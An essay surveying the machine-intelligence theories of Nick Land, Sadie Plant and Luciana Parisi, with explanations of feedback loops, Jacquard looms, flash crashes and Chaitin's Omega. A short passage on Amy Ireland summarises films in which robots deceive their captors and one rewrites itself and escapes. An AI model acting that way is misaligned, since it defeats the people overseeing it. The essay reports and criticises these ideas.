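# Sadie Plant, Luciana Parisi and Kodwo Eshun on machine intelligence after Nick Land's Warwick circle

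## Nick Land's account of machine intelligence and the people around it at Warwick

Nick Land (born 1962) is an English philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998. In essays of the 1990s he described computers, markets and the people who work in them as parts of a single intelligence that nobody directs or can stop. Much of this writing is associated with the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group that formed at Warwick in 1995 around the cultural theorist Sadie Plant and that Land later led. Plant published *Zeros + Ones* (1997), on women and computing. Luciana Parisi, who came to Warwick to study with Plant, became a philosopher of computation and wrote *Contagious Architecture* (2013). Kodwo Eshun, a music critic who worked with the group from outside, wrote *More Brilliant than the Sun* (1998), on Black electronic music and its science fiction. The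 three share much of Land's vocabulary, so it is easy to mistake them for his followers.

### Machines and feedback

The vocabulary starts with the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the French psychoanalyst Félix Guattari, who wrote *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) and *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980). They use the word "machine" for far more than hardware. In one of their examples, a breast produces a flow of milk, a baby's mouth cuts into the flow, and the two together do something that neither does alone. They call any working arrangement of this sort "machinic" if it produces effects without a mind in charge, whether or not its parts are living. A machinic arrangement takes shape as it runs, unlike a clock, whose maker had a purpose in mind before putting the parts together. It therefore makes sense to ask what goes into the arrangement, what comes out and how it works, but not who intended it.

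Land takes the idea over in "Machinic Desire" (1993), reprinted in *Fanged Noumena*, a 2011 collection of his writings. The essay treats desire as the running of circuits made of "flows, switches, and loops" rather than a feeling that somebody has, and a person is one component among others in these circuits. Following *Anti-Oedipus*, Land places the organism inside a machinic unconscious, reversing Freud's account of an unconscious inside the organism.

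His other borrowing is from cybernetics, the study of control and communication that the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Suppose a room is 1 degree too warm, and a thermostat removes half of the error in each round. The deviation is multiplied by 0.5 every time: 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, and after ten rounds about a thousandth of a degree. Now suppose somebody has wired the thermostat backwards, so that it adds half of the error instead. The deviation is multiplied by 1.5: 1.5, 2.25, about 3.4, and after ten rounds nearly 58 degrees. The first loop is negative feedback and the second is positive feedback. Both start from the same small error, and only the sign of the correction differs. (In a real house the heater would fail long before round ten. Physical runaways meet a limit somewhere, a point that Land's essays tend to pass over.)

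### Land's four claims

In his texts of the 1990s, Land claims that intelligence belongs to circuits and not to persons, that positive feedback drives it, that capital and AI are one process, and that human purposes cannot steer it. He never set these claims out as a list, and his prose draws as much on cyberpunk novels as on philosophy.

Plant and Land's essay *Cyberpositive* (1994) is about positive feedback. They had first presented it at a symposium in 1992, according to *Renegade Academia*, a long report on the CCRU by the music critic Simon Reynolds (1999). Plant and Land list the alarms of their day, among them global warming, AIDS, software viruses and the breakdown of economic management. People who live through these events see a catastrophe, the past coming apart, but Plant and Land propose the word "anastrophe" for them, meaning the future coming together. Wiener had valued negative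 feedback because it keeps systems stable. Plant and Land instead valued positive feedback, particularly the tendency of markets to produce disorder and break up whatever controls them. They acknowledged that this was not good news for everyone, and Reynolds quotes their line that "everything cyberpositive is an enemy of mankind".

In "Machinic Desire" Land adds that a runaway loop can replace what it began with, as well as enlarge it. His model comes from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who suggested that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals. On this account, DNA developed as a component of the crystals, took over the copying and finally did without them. Land also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought a comparable change was under way in how information passes from one generation to the next. In Land's story humanity takes the place of the clay, assembling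 its successor out of its own materials and then dropping away. Biologists have never confirmed the clay hypothesis, so it illustrates Land's story without providing evidence for it.

Land argues that thought needs no thinker because circuits can carry it out. He calls thought "a function of the real, something that matter can do", and he describes markets as the built-in intelligence of the economy. "Meltdown", which opens CCRU's *Abstract Culture (Swarms 1–3) + Selections from Digital Hyperstition* (2024), a reprint of the group's journal of 1997 to 1999, applies this idea to AI research. Land separates "formalist" AI, in which programmers write the rules of an expert system in advance, from "connectionist" AI, in which networks of simple units adjust their own links. He thinks formalist AI is confined. He calls connectionist AI "explosive and opportunistic", and predicts that people will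 be unable to capture its behaviour in a theory or forecast it. This was a good prediction for the 1990s, since neural networks now lead the field and their makers cannot fully predict them. Land's account is less helpful on markets. He offers no test for when a circuit counts as intelligent, so he gives no way to distinguish a market from a forest fire, which is also a positive feedback loop.

Land's most famous claim is that capital and AI are the same thing. In "Machinic Desire", he writes that what people take for the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent ...". His argument is roughly that competition makes firms replace wages with machines, which bring in profits that buy more machines. As credit takes over from metal money, investment depends more and more on expected future earnings. Production, meanwhile, depends more and more on machine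 intelligence. If these tendencies continue far enough, they meet in an automatic system that is both an economy and an intelligence.

The "future" in that sentence can be read as people's expectations of the future, with nothing travelling backwards in time. In "Hypervirus", another essay in *Fanged Noumena*, Land's example is hype, where a product sells today because of what buyers think it will become, and the sales help to make it so. But this reading makes human expectations central to the circuit, which Land does not want, and he has continued to speak seriously of influence from the future.

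"Swarmachines" is the collective version, written as a cut-up by CCRU members. It divides modern history into six stages of capitalist power, beginning in 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980 and 1996. The last, "Babylon", fuses AI, capital, the media and the military. The CCRU members ask in passing whether capital would really let "monkey-flake", meaning people, take any decision that mattered. Land gives the same dates in "Meltdown" and adds 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gap between dates halves each time, from 256 years down to 1, so the series converges on 2012.

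Land's picture of acceleration is neat, but his argument assumes a great deal. A quantity that grows by half in every round can become infinite by a particular date only if the rounds keep getting shorter, which Land assumes without deriving. He also calls the curve "logistic", a term for growth that levels off. Historians do not usually find events spaced by powers of two, so Land very probably chose the dates to fit the arithmetic. The predicted end point, 2012, passed without the outcome he described.

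Land does not expect humans to control the runaway growth of markets and machines. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", he writes in "Meltdown", where man is "a problem, drag" that capital has to overcome. He recognises that people try to regulate the process, and he groups the family, the state and the individual self together as a "Human Security System" that acts as large-scale negative feedback. He expects this system to fail because knowledge of a chaotic process feeds back into the process and makes it harder to predict. This is the weakest part of his argument, because an unpredictable process can still be stopped. If people get the feedback multiplier below 1, so that each change produces a smaller one, the runaway ends whether or not they could have forecast its course. Land would have to show that nobody can do this for markets or machines, but he mostly just asserts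 it.

Land's politics also raise a difficulty. In a passage he quotes, Deleuze and Guattari ask whether the revolutionary path might be to go further with the market instead of withdrawing from it, and they hedge the question with a "perhaps". Land turns it into a programme of "ever more uninhibited marketization". But if human purposes make no difference, urging people to speed up the process has no effect.

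Judith Williamson, a cultural historian at Middlesex University, made some of these criticisms at the time. She told Reynolds that the group suffered from "inevitabilism", by which she meant that its talk of flows excused everyone from moral judgement and wrote human will out of history. She also thought that the CCRU used chaos and complexity theory as metaphor while denying that it did so. Steve Goodman, a CCRU member, defended the analysis as materialist, arguing that parallel processes occur at every scale, from geology to culture. The parallels may well exist, but a shared pattern does not prove a shared cause, and Land's claim that capital and AI are identical depends on a shared cause.

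### Later statements

Land returned to the question of steering in the 2010s, when he attacked the orthogonality thesis on his blog *Xenosystems*. The thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence that cares only about making paperclips. Land starts from a point Bostrom grants, that more intelligence helps with nearly any goal. He argues that a system that uses its intelligence to increase its intelligence will beat one that diverts effort to paperclips or to human welfare, so intelligence tends to become its own goal. But the thesis claims only that such minds are possible, not that they would win a competition. A paperclip-maker that foresaw the competition could also work just as hard at improving itself and make its paperclips afterwards. Land's view of capital has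 not changed. His *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) calls the distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration "wholly artificial", and the journalist d'Ancona, in *Nick Land the dark magus of AI*, sums up his long-held view as "capitalism is AI". In October 2025 Land told Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, that even cautious people now spoke of artificial general intelligence by about 2027. "We don't control the current," he said. He thought the only agency left to people was "alignment", by which he meant cooperating with the process. AI researchers use the same word for the opposite task, fitting the machines to human aims.

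### Who stood where

Plant was Land's colleague and co-author, not his student. She wrote her doctorate at Manchester on the Situationists, a group of French radicals, and taught cultural studies at Birmingham before Warwick gave her a research fellowship in 1995. Andrew Benjamin, then director of graduate studies in philosophy, told Reynolds that the unit began as a centre organised around Plant's interests and staffed largely by postgraduates she had brought from Birmingham. She resigned in March 1997, before the university had finished the paperwork. Land directed the unit for one more year while Warwick wound it down, then gave up his own post. The remaining members carried on from an office in Leamington Spa. Plant told Reynolds that she could not go along with the group's later interest in numerology.

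The change of leadership affects how one reads the texts. Peter Heft, who edited the CCRU reprint, quotes Nicholas Blincoe, who completed a PhD at Warwick in 1993, as saying that the group felt "much more feminist and queer" than people now remember. Blincoe contrasts the group's many ideas of desire with the pull towards death in Land's own papers. The journal's contents partly support him, since it published work on cyberfeminism and Afrofuturism alongside "Meltdown".

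Parisi's connection to Land's circle also came through Plant. Maya B. Kronic, a Warwick student at the time under the name Robin Mackay, told Haworth in *Towards a Transcendental Deduction of Jungle (Interview) (Part 1)* that Parisi was among the students who came to work with Plant in the unit's first year. The third issue of *Abstract Culture* (winter 1998) includes "Amphibious Maidens", which Parisi wrote with two other members, Suzanne Livingston and Anna Greenspan. This is good evidence that Parisi belonged to the unit, but it is no evidence that she was Land's disciple.

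Eshun was less closely involved. He had studied elsewhere and wrote for magazines such as *The Wire*. Reynolds calls him an "associate member" of the unit and says he was guest of honour at its Afro-Futures seminar and spoke at its 1996 conference. Eshun published "Motion Capture" and "Abducted by Audio" in *Abstract Culture*. When he spoke to Reynolds about the CCRU, he referred to its members as "they" and described them as a gang, "PhD students with attitude".

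Accounts differ on when the unit began and who founded it. In a message to Reynolds, the CCRU gave the date as October 1995. Kronic, speaking to Haworth, thought it was 1996 but warned that the memory might be faulty. But Kronic also dates "Swarmachines", which lists the CCRU among its credits, to January 1996, and that fits the earlier date better. Sobchak names Land as a co-founder, while Reynolds and Kronic name only Plant. Benjamin said that the CCRU had never officially existed, although he mentioned a door with its name on it and students who met in the room behind it.

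The CCRU's role in Virtual Futures, the conference series on technology and culture that made Warwick's name in this field, is also disputed. Reynolds credits the 1994 and 1995 events to postgraduates attached to Benjamin's research centre and writes that the CCRU "wholly organised" the third, in 1996. Kronic, who helped to organise the 1996 event, remembers a split between people who wanted hard science and a CCRU faction that wanted performance, and describes something short of a takeover. In 2017 the conference's Twitter account dismissed any CCRU role as revisionist history. The first two conferences took place before the CCRU existed, although some of Plant's Birmingham students performed at the second. There is good evidence that the unit was present in 1996, but accounts differ on how much of the event it ran.

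## Sadie Plant on weaving, networks and intelligence without a designer

*Zeros + Ones*, which came out in the year Plant left Warwick, is hard to summarise. Ann Treneman, who interviewed Plant for *The Independent* in *Sadie Plant* (1997), counted 75 "mini-chapters" and advised people to read it like poetry. Plant had set out much of the book's argument more directly in *The Future Looms*, a 1995 essay. She argues that computers came out of automated weaving. Women did the weaving, and later did much of the work of running and programming computers. Men treated both women and machines as tools. In her account, machines are now becoming able to organise themselves without anyone having planned it, and this loosens men's control over both.

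This made Plant the best-known theorist of cyberfeminism, a 1990s movement that treated digital networks as a tool or ally in women's liberation. In *The Most Radical Philosopher*, the philosopher Vincent Lê (2022) credits the word jointly to Plant and VNS Matrix, a group of Australian artists. Plant was uneasy with it and told Treneman that she had never called herself a cyberfeminist, although she had endorsed a "cybernetic feminism" in print two years earlier.

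### From the loom to the Analytical Engine

A weaver once needed two or three weeks to set up a loom for a complicated pattern. In eighteenth-century Lyon, Basile Bouchon used a roll of punched paper to select the threads, and his successor Falcon replaced the roll with cards. In the early 1800s Joseph Marie Jacquard strung the cards together so that the loom could run through them in order. *The First Digital Book* (2022), an article about a silk prayer book woven on one of these looms, describes the cards' logic as binary, with each segment of a card controlling one lengthwise thread or a set of them.

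Suppose a card has eight positions and reads 10110010, where 1 is a hole and 0 is solid card. The holes lift threads 1, 3, 4 and 7, and the other four stay down. The shuttle carries the crosswise thread under the raised threads and over the rest to make one row of cloth, and then the next card moves into place. Eight positions allow 256 different cards. Charles Babbage, the English engineer who designed the first general-purpose computer, owned a silk portrait of Jacquard that took about 24,000 cards to weave. By Plant's figures, each card had room for over 1,000 holes, so the portrait required about 24 million yes-or-no choices, or 3 megabytes.

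A loom of this kind has much in common with a computer. Its instructions are separate from its mechanism, so changing the cards makes the same loom weave a different cloth. If the weaver ties the last card to the first, the pattern repeats. But what happens in the cloth doesn't affect which card comes next. If a thread snaps at row 40, card 41 still follows. A Jacquard loom cannot store or read a result, so no set of cards can make it choose its next step based on one, as a computer does when it keeps subtracting 1 from a number until nothing is left.

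Babbage's Analytical Engine, which he designed in the 1830s and never finished, had both. It had a "store" for numbers and a "mill" that worked on them, terms he took from the textile industry, and it could wind its cards backwards to reuse a group of them. In *Zeros + Ones*, Plant reports Babbage's remark that the Engine was "eating its own tail", because the results of one calculation could change the instructions for the next. She sees this as a further development of weaving, but weaving seems to stop being a very useful comparison at this point.

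Plant builds on a comparison by Ada Lovelace. In 1843 Lovelace translated a paper on Babbage's Analytical Engine by the Italian engineer Louis Menabrea and added notes three times as long as the paper. She wrote that the Engine "weaves algebraical patterns" as the loom weaves flowers and leaves. Plant thinks this is "more than a metaphor". Plant also calls the notes the first example of computer programming, but historians dispute this because Babbage had drafted programs of his own a few years earlier.

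Historians of textiles also doubt that the computer descends from weaving. Ellen Harlizius-Klück, in *Weaving as Binary Art and the Algebra of Patterns* (2017), points out that Jacquard's device only replaced the drawboy, the assistant who had pulled the cords by hand. A weaver can make any fabric without the device, which she describes as a peripheral for bringing data to the loom. Cloth already had a binary structure, because one thread must go either over or under another. She also cites Martin and Virginia Davis's article "Mistaken Ancestry" (2005). She agrees with Plant on one point, that control moved from the weaver to the machine. Babbage did take his cards from Jacquard, but Plant's sentence "The computer emerges out of the history of weaving" claims far more than that.

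The next link, from Babbage to modern computers, is weaker. Plant says that the Harvard Mark 1 of 1944 was based on Babbage's designs. Howard Aiken, who conceived the Mark 1, admired Babbage, but his machine at first lacked conditional branching, the feature that most clearly separated the Engine from a loom. Plant's case for indirect influence is stronger. Babbage's demand for precise parts pushed the toolmakers who worked with him, including Joseph Whitworth, towards standard screw threads, which later engineers depended on. Plant describes the Engine as assembling the components "from which it would eventually be built", but an ordinary historian could describe the same events without suggesting that the future influenced them.

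### Women's work and the number zero

Plant's history of women and machines extends well beyond Lovelace to mill hands, typists, telephonists, the women whose job title was "computer", and Grace Hopper, who programmed the Mark 1. It also includes the women who later assembled silicon chips. Besides crediting these women, Plant argues that women had long carried men's messages, kept their records and done their sums, so computers took on a role that women already had.

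This is valuable social history, but it doesn't show a special bond between women and computers. Employers gave these jobs to women largely because they ranked the work as clerical and could pay less for it. Plant wrote that "the more sophisticated the machines, the more female the workforce becomes", and expected women to outnumber men at work in Britain and the United States by the end of the century, which did not happen. Women's share of American computer science degrees had been falling for about a decade when the book came out.

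The philosophical part of Plant's argument concerns zero. She says the digits 1 and 0 look like a perfect couple, and people easily line them up with other pairs, such as something and nothing, active and passive, or man and woman. Freud had described women by what they lack. The philosopher Luce Irigaray replied that, by defining woman this way, Western thought has never had two sexes, only man and a defective copy of man. Plant puts this as arithmetic: "Male and female add up to man."

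She then turns to the history of mathematics for a different account of zero. Roman numerals have no zero. Indian mathematicians wrote one to mark an empty column, and it reached Europe through Arabic scholars and Asian traders. An Italian manual of 1478 explained that zero has no value by itself but increases the value of the figures it joins. The zeros on the card in the example work the same way. Read as a binary number, 10110010 is 178, but without its zeros it becomes 1111, which is 15. The threads that stay down are as necessary to the cloth as the ones that rise. In her essay "On the Matrix", Plant concludes that zero is "the very possibility of all the ones" rather than the opposite of one.

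The arithmetic is right, and it is a good reply to anyone who thinks zero means nothing. It can't support the claim about women, because the two symbols in machine code could be swapped. A loom-builder could decide that holes keep threads down, punch 01001101 instead, and weave the same cloth. No fact about computers makes zero female. Plant is drawing an analogy between zero and women, based on people having wrongly taken both for an absence.

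### Programmed and learned intelligence

In *The Future Looms* Plant traces how control shifts in several stages. Jacquard's loom takes over selecting threads. The Analytical Engine manages its own calculations but, as Lovelace wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Alan Turing's work makes it possible to write programs that change themselves, although a master program keeps final control. In later software many small programs, known as demons, share a workspace, and each acts when its own conditions are met. Plant describes the outcome as "an agency, of sorts, which has no need of a subject position", meaning that the system gets things done although no part of it is in charge.

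That last stage supports Plant's argument less than it seems to, because a system can spread control among many parts without learning anything. Her example comes from Allen Newell, a founder of the programmed school of AI, whose colleagues wrote such rules by hand.

The central claim of Plant's "The Virtual Complexity of Culture" (1996) is that "intelligence cannot be taught: it is instead something that has to be learned." The theorist Amy Ireland quotes it in *Scrap Metal and Fabric*, an essay on the Diffractions Collective's website. Plant's distinction resembles Land's between formalist and connectionist AI. She uses "taught" for rules handed down by a programmer and "learned" for abilities that build up from below as connections change. She applies this to brains, cultures and markets as well as computers, and sees intelligence as something these systems do without needing an outside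 mind to supply it.

She connected this with gender in *Post-Cyberfeminism?* (1998), an interview with the critic Nat Muller in the online magazine *Fringecore*. She said that intuition was the most discredited kind of knowledge because people associated it with women, and that the word was now almost a technical term for what connectionist networks do. She argued that anyone who wants a machine to think has to let it be intuitive. She enjoyed the irony that the old logical model of thought had undermined itself, rather than being brought down by feminism. She had told Treneman much the same a year earlier, predicting that computers would come to work like what nineteenth-century doctors called hysterical thinking, leaping about and shifting work elsewhere whenever a part failed.

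Plant, like Land, was right on the main question. Nobody writes down the rules by which today's trained neural networks recognise a face or finish a sentence. These networks also keep working when a few of their units fail, which is roughly what Plant told Treneman.

But training is much less bottom-up than Plant suggests. The connections in a network organise themselves towards a target that people set. Engineers choose the data and decide what counts as an error, and the training procedure uses that one measure to adjust every connection. Companies then train the network further until it behaves as they want. The computing costs so much that a small number of firms do most of the work on the most advanced systems. Intuition has not replaced logic either. Current systems perform best when they work through a problem in steps, and in mathematics people check the results with logical proof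 software.

The loom also fits badly into this account. By Plant's own distinction it is a programmed machine, perhaps the purest example, because someone has decided every lift of every thread before the weaving starts. Lê is wrong to write that machines like the Jacquard loom "started exhibiting self-organizing behavior patterns". The history of weaving leads towards the kind of computing that Plant thinks is on its way out, not towards neural networks.

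The internet is a better example for Plant's argument. A message travels as separate packets, which may take different routes and are reassembled at the far end, so damage in one place rarely stops the traffic. No central office built the network or holds a complete map of it. In *Zeros + Ones*, Plant acknowledges "military influence, government censorship, and corporate power", and she notes that big companies were already copying the decentralised style. She might have added that although nobody designed the network's shape, it grew from protocols that engineers wrote, the shared rules for routing packets.

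### Is the link natural, and is there any politics in it?

The Finnish writer and artist Susanna Paasonen objected in *Digital, Human, Animal, Plant* (1998) that Plant treats the link between women and machines as natural. Paasonen argues that "woman" in Irigaray's writing is a figure from the texts of male philosophers, which Irigaray imitates in order to expose it. Plant turns this parody of a stereotype into a description of actual women, their bodies and their ancestors. She supports the description with research on brains and sensitivity to touch, and extends the alliance between women and machines to plants and bacteria. Paasonen adds that the women in Plant's story are mostly white and Western, and that Plant writes as if class and ethnicity did not divide them.

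Paasonen's other complaint is about politics. In an interview with the magazine *Geekgirl*, Plant had said that "as machines get more autonomous, so do the women", and had called the change almost automatic. If so, women would not have to fight for liberation. Plant was also relaxed about access to the internet, predicting that people would soon be asking how to avoid it. Paasonen replied that many countries still lacked telephones, and that access depended on political and economic decisions. She also asked who gains when insecure, badly paid work counts as "feminisation".

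Plant's book is more guarded than her interviews. In *Zeros + Ones* she denies "technological, or any other, determinism" and writes that political struggles "have not been incidental". She reports that American women earned 75 cents for every dollar men earned, and that many were stuck in jobs that men had turned down. In *Post-Cyberfeminism?* she rejects both biological determinism and the view that gender is purely a social construction. She says that certain traits gather around each sex over centuries, socially and physically, but never become fixed. She also asks her critics a fair question: if political will were enough, feminism could have succeeded at any time in the past 2,500 years, so why did it happen in the twentieth century? She answers that industrial and technical change made it possible. That is plausible, but it makes technology a condition of liberation and doesn't show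 that liberation follows automatically.

Lê defends Plant by giving up the part of her theory that critics attack. He reads her as caring less about women than about qualities men have traditionally called feminine, such as fluid identity and irrationality, which machines now display more fully than women do. He calls this "a feminism without women". His reading answers the charge of essentialism, because it attributes these qualities to a stereotype rather than to women's nature, but it also removes most of the reason to call the theory feminist. It also conflicts with what Plant wrote. Lê says she is not suggesting that real women benefit from the new economy, but in *Zeros + Ones* she says that shifts in employment disrupt men and that it is "women who they benefit", and she praises the success rate of women's businesses.

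In *Sadie Plant's Speculative Turn*, his introduction to a Spanish collection of her essays, Federico Fernández Giordano offers a different defense. He argues that an essence is fixed, so a theory that associates women with fluidity can't be essentialist. That doesn't follow, because "women are always changeable" is still a claim about what women always are. Plant's own answer to Muller, that the traits are real for now and will pass, is better than either defender's.

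### Plant beside Land

Plant agrees with Land that intelligence belongs to arrangements of parts rather than to persons, and that attempts to control a process tend to strengthen it. She also shares his interest in the future influencing the past. In *Zeros + Ones* she says that cyberspace grew "as though the present was being reeled into a future" that had been guiding the past. Her "as though" makes the claim more cautious than Land's usually were. In *The Future Looms* she drops this caution and imagines a network weaving itself in "a future which has no place for historical man".

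"Man" in that phrase mostly means the male sex and its idea of itself, and here Plant differs from Land. His runaway process has no human beneficiaries, while hers favours women. She therefore has to explain, as Land does not, why a process that nobody directs should favour anyone. Plant answers that women had always had to juggle tasks, change jobs and adapt, and that the new economy happened to reward this. Muller asked about the women who solder chips in factories. "Exploitation is exploitation", Plant replied in *Post-Cyberfeminism?*, but she thought that a little money of their own gave these women more freedom than confinement to the home, and that their position could change within a generation. This is an ordinary claim about labour markets that evidence could count against, unlike Land's claim about an invasion from the future.

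Capital also plays a smaller part in Plant's work than in Land's. In *Zeros + Ones* it is one force among several, and she hopes that very small payments between users might threaten the corporations on the internet. Fernández Giordano contrasts her liking for street markets and do-it-yourself networks with Land's later politics. He also quotes a 2017 interview in which she spoke of wanting to write about "rather unfashionable commitments to a politics of liberation and equality". She was talking about philosophy and politics rather than AI, but Land seems unlikely to have said the same.

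### Later versions

Other writers took the strangest parts of Plant's work further. In "Amphibious Maidens" (1998), Anna Greenspan, Suzanne Livingston and Luciana Parisi connect the menstruating body to the earth's iron core and describe the egg as copying itself in a loop, outside the line from father to son. In *Black Circuit* (2017), Amy Ireland connects that loop to Plant's zero and applies both to AI. To pass Turing's test, a machine must convince a judge that it is human, which means hiding what it can do. Ireland argues that women in a world run by men have long had practice at this. Her evidence is mainly two films. In *Ex Machina*, two female-looking robots deceive the men who hold them. In *Automata*, a sex robot freed from the rule against self-modification builds a successor beyond any human designer's abilities and leaves across the wasteland. *Ex Machina* illustrates the idea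 well, but because it is fiction, it doesn't show what a real machine would do. In *Scrap Metal and Fabric*, Ireland links Plant back to Land by proposing that his "patchwork", a world of small competing city-states, could work as a single distributed AI.

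## Luciana Parisi on what algorithms cannot compute

Parisi looks for machine intelligence in the program, whereas Plant looked for it in networks that learn and regarded programmed machines as the old kind, which only obeyed. *Contagious Architecture* (Parisi, 2013), a book about software in architecture and design, argues that computation is a way of thinking in its own right. She calls it "soft thought", meaning thought that belongs to algorithms and does not copy human thinking. Her main support comes from mathematics, where some numbers are well defined but no algorithm can produce them. She believes these "incomputable" quantities are present in every program, so a machine can follow fixed rules and still arrive at something the rules did not settle in advance.

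The argument is easier to follow in Parisi's short essay *Instrumental Reason, Algorithmic Capitalism, and the Incomputable* (2015), which replies to critical theorists who think that computers reduce thought to mechanical steps in the service of profit. She largely agrees that computers serve profit, but not that they make thought mechanical.

### Trading faster than people can react

Parisi opens with the stock market, an example she takes from a 2013 paper by the physicist Neil Johnson's group, which had set out the same findings a year earlier. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden jumps. They counted cases where a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such events, an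 average of at least a dozen per trading day. One crash lasted 25 milliseconds. These events became so common that many traders stopped tracking them, according to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* (2017).

A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to see that her king is in checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice a danger and react. Johnson and colleagues found that market events lasting more than a second followed a statistical pattern familiar from ordinary markets, but shorter ones did not. They concluded that below one second the market enters an "all-machine phase". Parisi adopts the phrase and describes the algorithms as working "outside of human control and comprehension".

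Speed alone shows neither. A car's airbag also inflates faster than the driver can react, but nobody thinks airbags are beyond human control. People control fast machines through rules they set beforehand, and Johnson and colleagues recommend such rules for markets.

Their explanation of the crashes is also awkward for Parisi, because it blames simple programs doing the same thing at the same time, which is nearly the opposite of a thought nobody could compute. In their model, each trader watches the last few price moves and picks a strategy. If traders look back over *m* moves, there are 2^(*m*+1) possible strategies. With ten moves there are 2,048, so a thousand traders mostly do different things. With three moves there are only 16, so about 60 traders share each one, and when they all sell at once the price collapses. A program that has to act within milliseconds must be simple, so fast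 programs end up sharing a few strategies. Just before a big jump the model becomes "largely deterministic", and a few extra traders with opposing strategies could prevent the jump.

Later research casts doubt on the machines' role as well. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60 per cent of events, so a feedback loop between algorithms need not have been responsible. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) counted 526 events among 100 heavily traded American stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. American Airlines alone had 444 on one day in January 2021, during a short squeeze, when traders who had bet against the stock rushed to buy it back. Henrichs and colleagues think the usual cause is a brief shortage of standing offers to buy or sell,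 which lets one order move the price a long way, whether a person or a program placed it. They don't rule out other causes.

### The halting problem and Omega

Parisi's argument could hold without this example, because it depends on the mathematics. In 1936 Alan Turing asked whether any method could tell, for every possible program, whether it will finish or run for ever. Running the program isn't enough, since one that has been going for a year may stop tomorrow.

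If a checker could always correctly tell whether a program halts, somebody could use it to build a contrary program. Given the text of any program, the contrary program uses the checker to find out whether that program would halt when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. It loops for ever if the answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "runs for ever". When the contrary program runs on its own text, either answer the checker gives about it will be wrong, so no such checker can exist.

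In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin packed this result into a single number, Omega. Take a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program, and write its programs as strings of 0s and 1s in such a way that no program is the beginning of another. (Mathematicians call such a machine "prefix-free".) Toss a coin for each digit until the digits make up a complete program. A program *p* that is |*p*| digits long comes up with probability 2^(−|*p*|), and Omega is the probability that the program which comes up will halt:

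Ω = Σ 2^(−|*p*|), summed over all programs *p* that halt.

A toy machine might have only four programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111, of which 0 and 110 halt. Program 0 has a probability of 1/2 and program 110 has a probability of 1/8, so the toy Omega is 0.625, or 0.101 in binary.

A real universal machine has infinitely many programs. A mathematician can approach its Omega from below by running more and more of them for longer and adding each one's share when it halts. But some programs still running may halt later, and nobody can tell in general how much remains to be added.

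The toy machine also helps to explain why no cleverer method exists. Suppose somebody knows that Omega is 0.101 in binary, or 0.625, but doesn't know which programs halt. They run all four side by side. Once 0 and 110 have stopped, the total has reached 0.625, so 10 and 111 can never stop, because either would push the total too high. Similarly, the first thousand digits of a real Omega would be enough to determine whether each program up to a thousand digits long halts. An algorithm that produced all the digits would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing had proved impossible.

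Omega's digits have no pattern either. Chaitin measured the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros contain very little information because a short program can print them, whereas printing the results of a million coin tosses almost always takes a program about a million digits long. Printing Omega's first *n* digits likewise takes a program of roughly *n* digits, so mathematicians call Omega "random" even though it is a fixed number.

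### From Omega to soft thought

Parisi connects this number to thought through the English philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, her main philosophical source. Whitehead used the word "prehension" for the way one thing registers another and takes it into its own make-up, with or without consciousness. Parisi and Portanova (2011), in *Soft thought (in architecture and choreography)*, give the examples of a stone that prehends the water it falls into and a number that prehends the number added to it. A physical prehension takes up something that exists, while a conceptual prehension takes up an unrealized possibility.

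One of Parisi and Portanova's examples is a website that turns a dance by the choreographer William Forsythe into data. The software physically prehends the recorded movements. The dance is built on counterpoint, in which the dancers respond to one another's movements and briefly align. Parisi and Portanova treat counterpoint as a possibility that can take many definite forms, such as a step, a diagram or a piece of furniture. The software gives it one of these forms by marking the moments of alignment on the screen, which they count as conceptual prehension. They call this activity in software generally "soft thought".

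They also include Omega among the possibilities, and write of "the binary infinity of Omega implicit in every computational process". The reasoning seems to be that every program handles finite strings of digits but works in relation to infinite strings that no program can produce. On this view, registering what is not given is already a kind of thinking, so every program thinks. In the 2015 essay, Parisi adds that Turing had left the incomputable at the outer edge of computation, and that Chaitin found it inside, where it "infects" the rules.

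But Omega is a sum over all the programs of a machine, not a part of any one of them, and a program that adds 2 and 3 makes no use of it. Whitehead's philosophy can't close this gap, because it holds that everything that exists has a mental side. If that is enough for thought, then both software and gravel think, and the mathematics is unnecessary. If software thinks in some way that gravel doesn't, Parisi still has to explain the difference, which Omega was meant to do.

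### Does a program put out more than it takes in?

Parisi does have a reason for placing Omega inside the program. She reports Chaitin as explaining that in every computation "the output is always greater than the input". As she tells it, data grow during processing, and the new parts take over from the instructions. (She also says that the name Omega refers to the probability that the number is infinite. It is the probability that a program halts, and it lies between 0 and 1.)

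The claim is false if "greater" means longer, since a program that counts the words in a novel takes in several hundred thousand characters and outputs a few digits. If "greater" means containing more information, Chaitin's theory contradicts the claim. Adding the instruction "run this program on this input" to the shortest description of a program and its input gives a complete description of the output. A deterministic program's output therefore contains no more algorithmic information than the program and input together, apart from the fixed length of the added instruction.

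Language models are no exception, although they can answer the same question differently each time. Their software uses a random-number generator to choose among likely next words. Computers also round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. If an engineer fixes both the seed, which is the generator's starting number, and how the chips do their arithmetic, the same model repeats its answer to the same prompt word for word, with no variation left for anything incomputable to explain.

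Programs can still surprise the people who write them. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, but a chess program can find a move that no grandmaster had considered. The move followed from the rules, but nobody could see it without doing the calculation. In this sense, a machine can produce something new without Omega, because the best move in chess is computable.

### Reading the claim as philosophy

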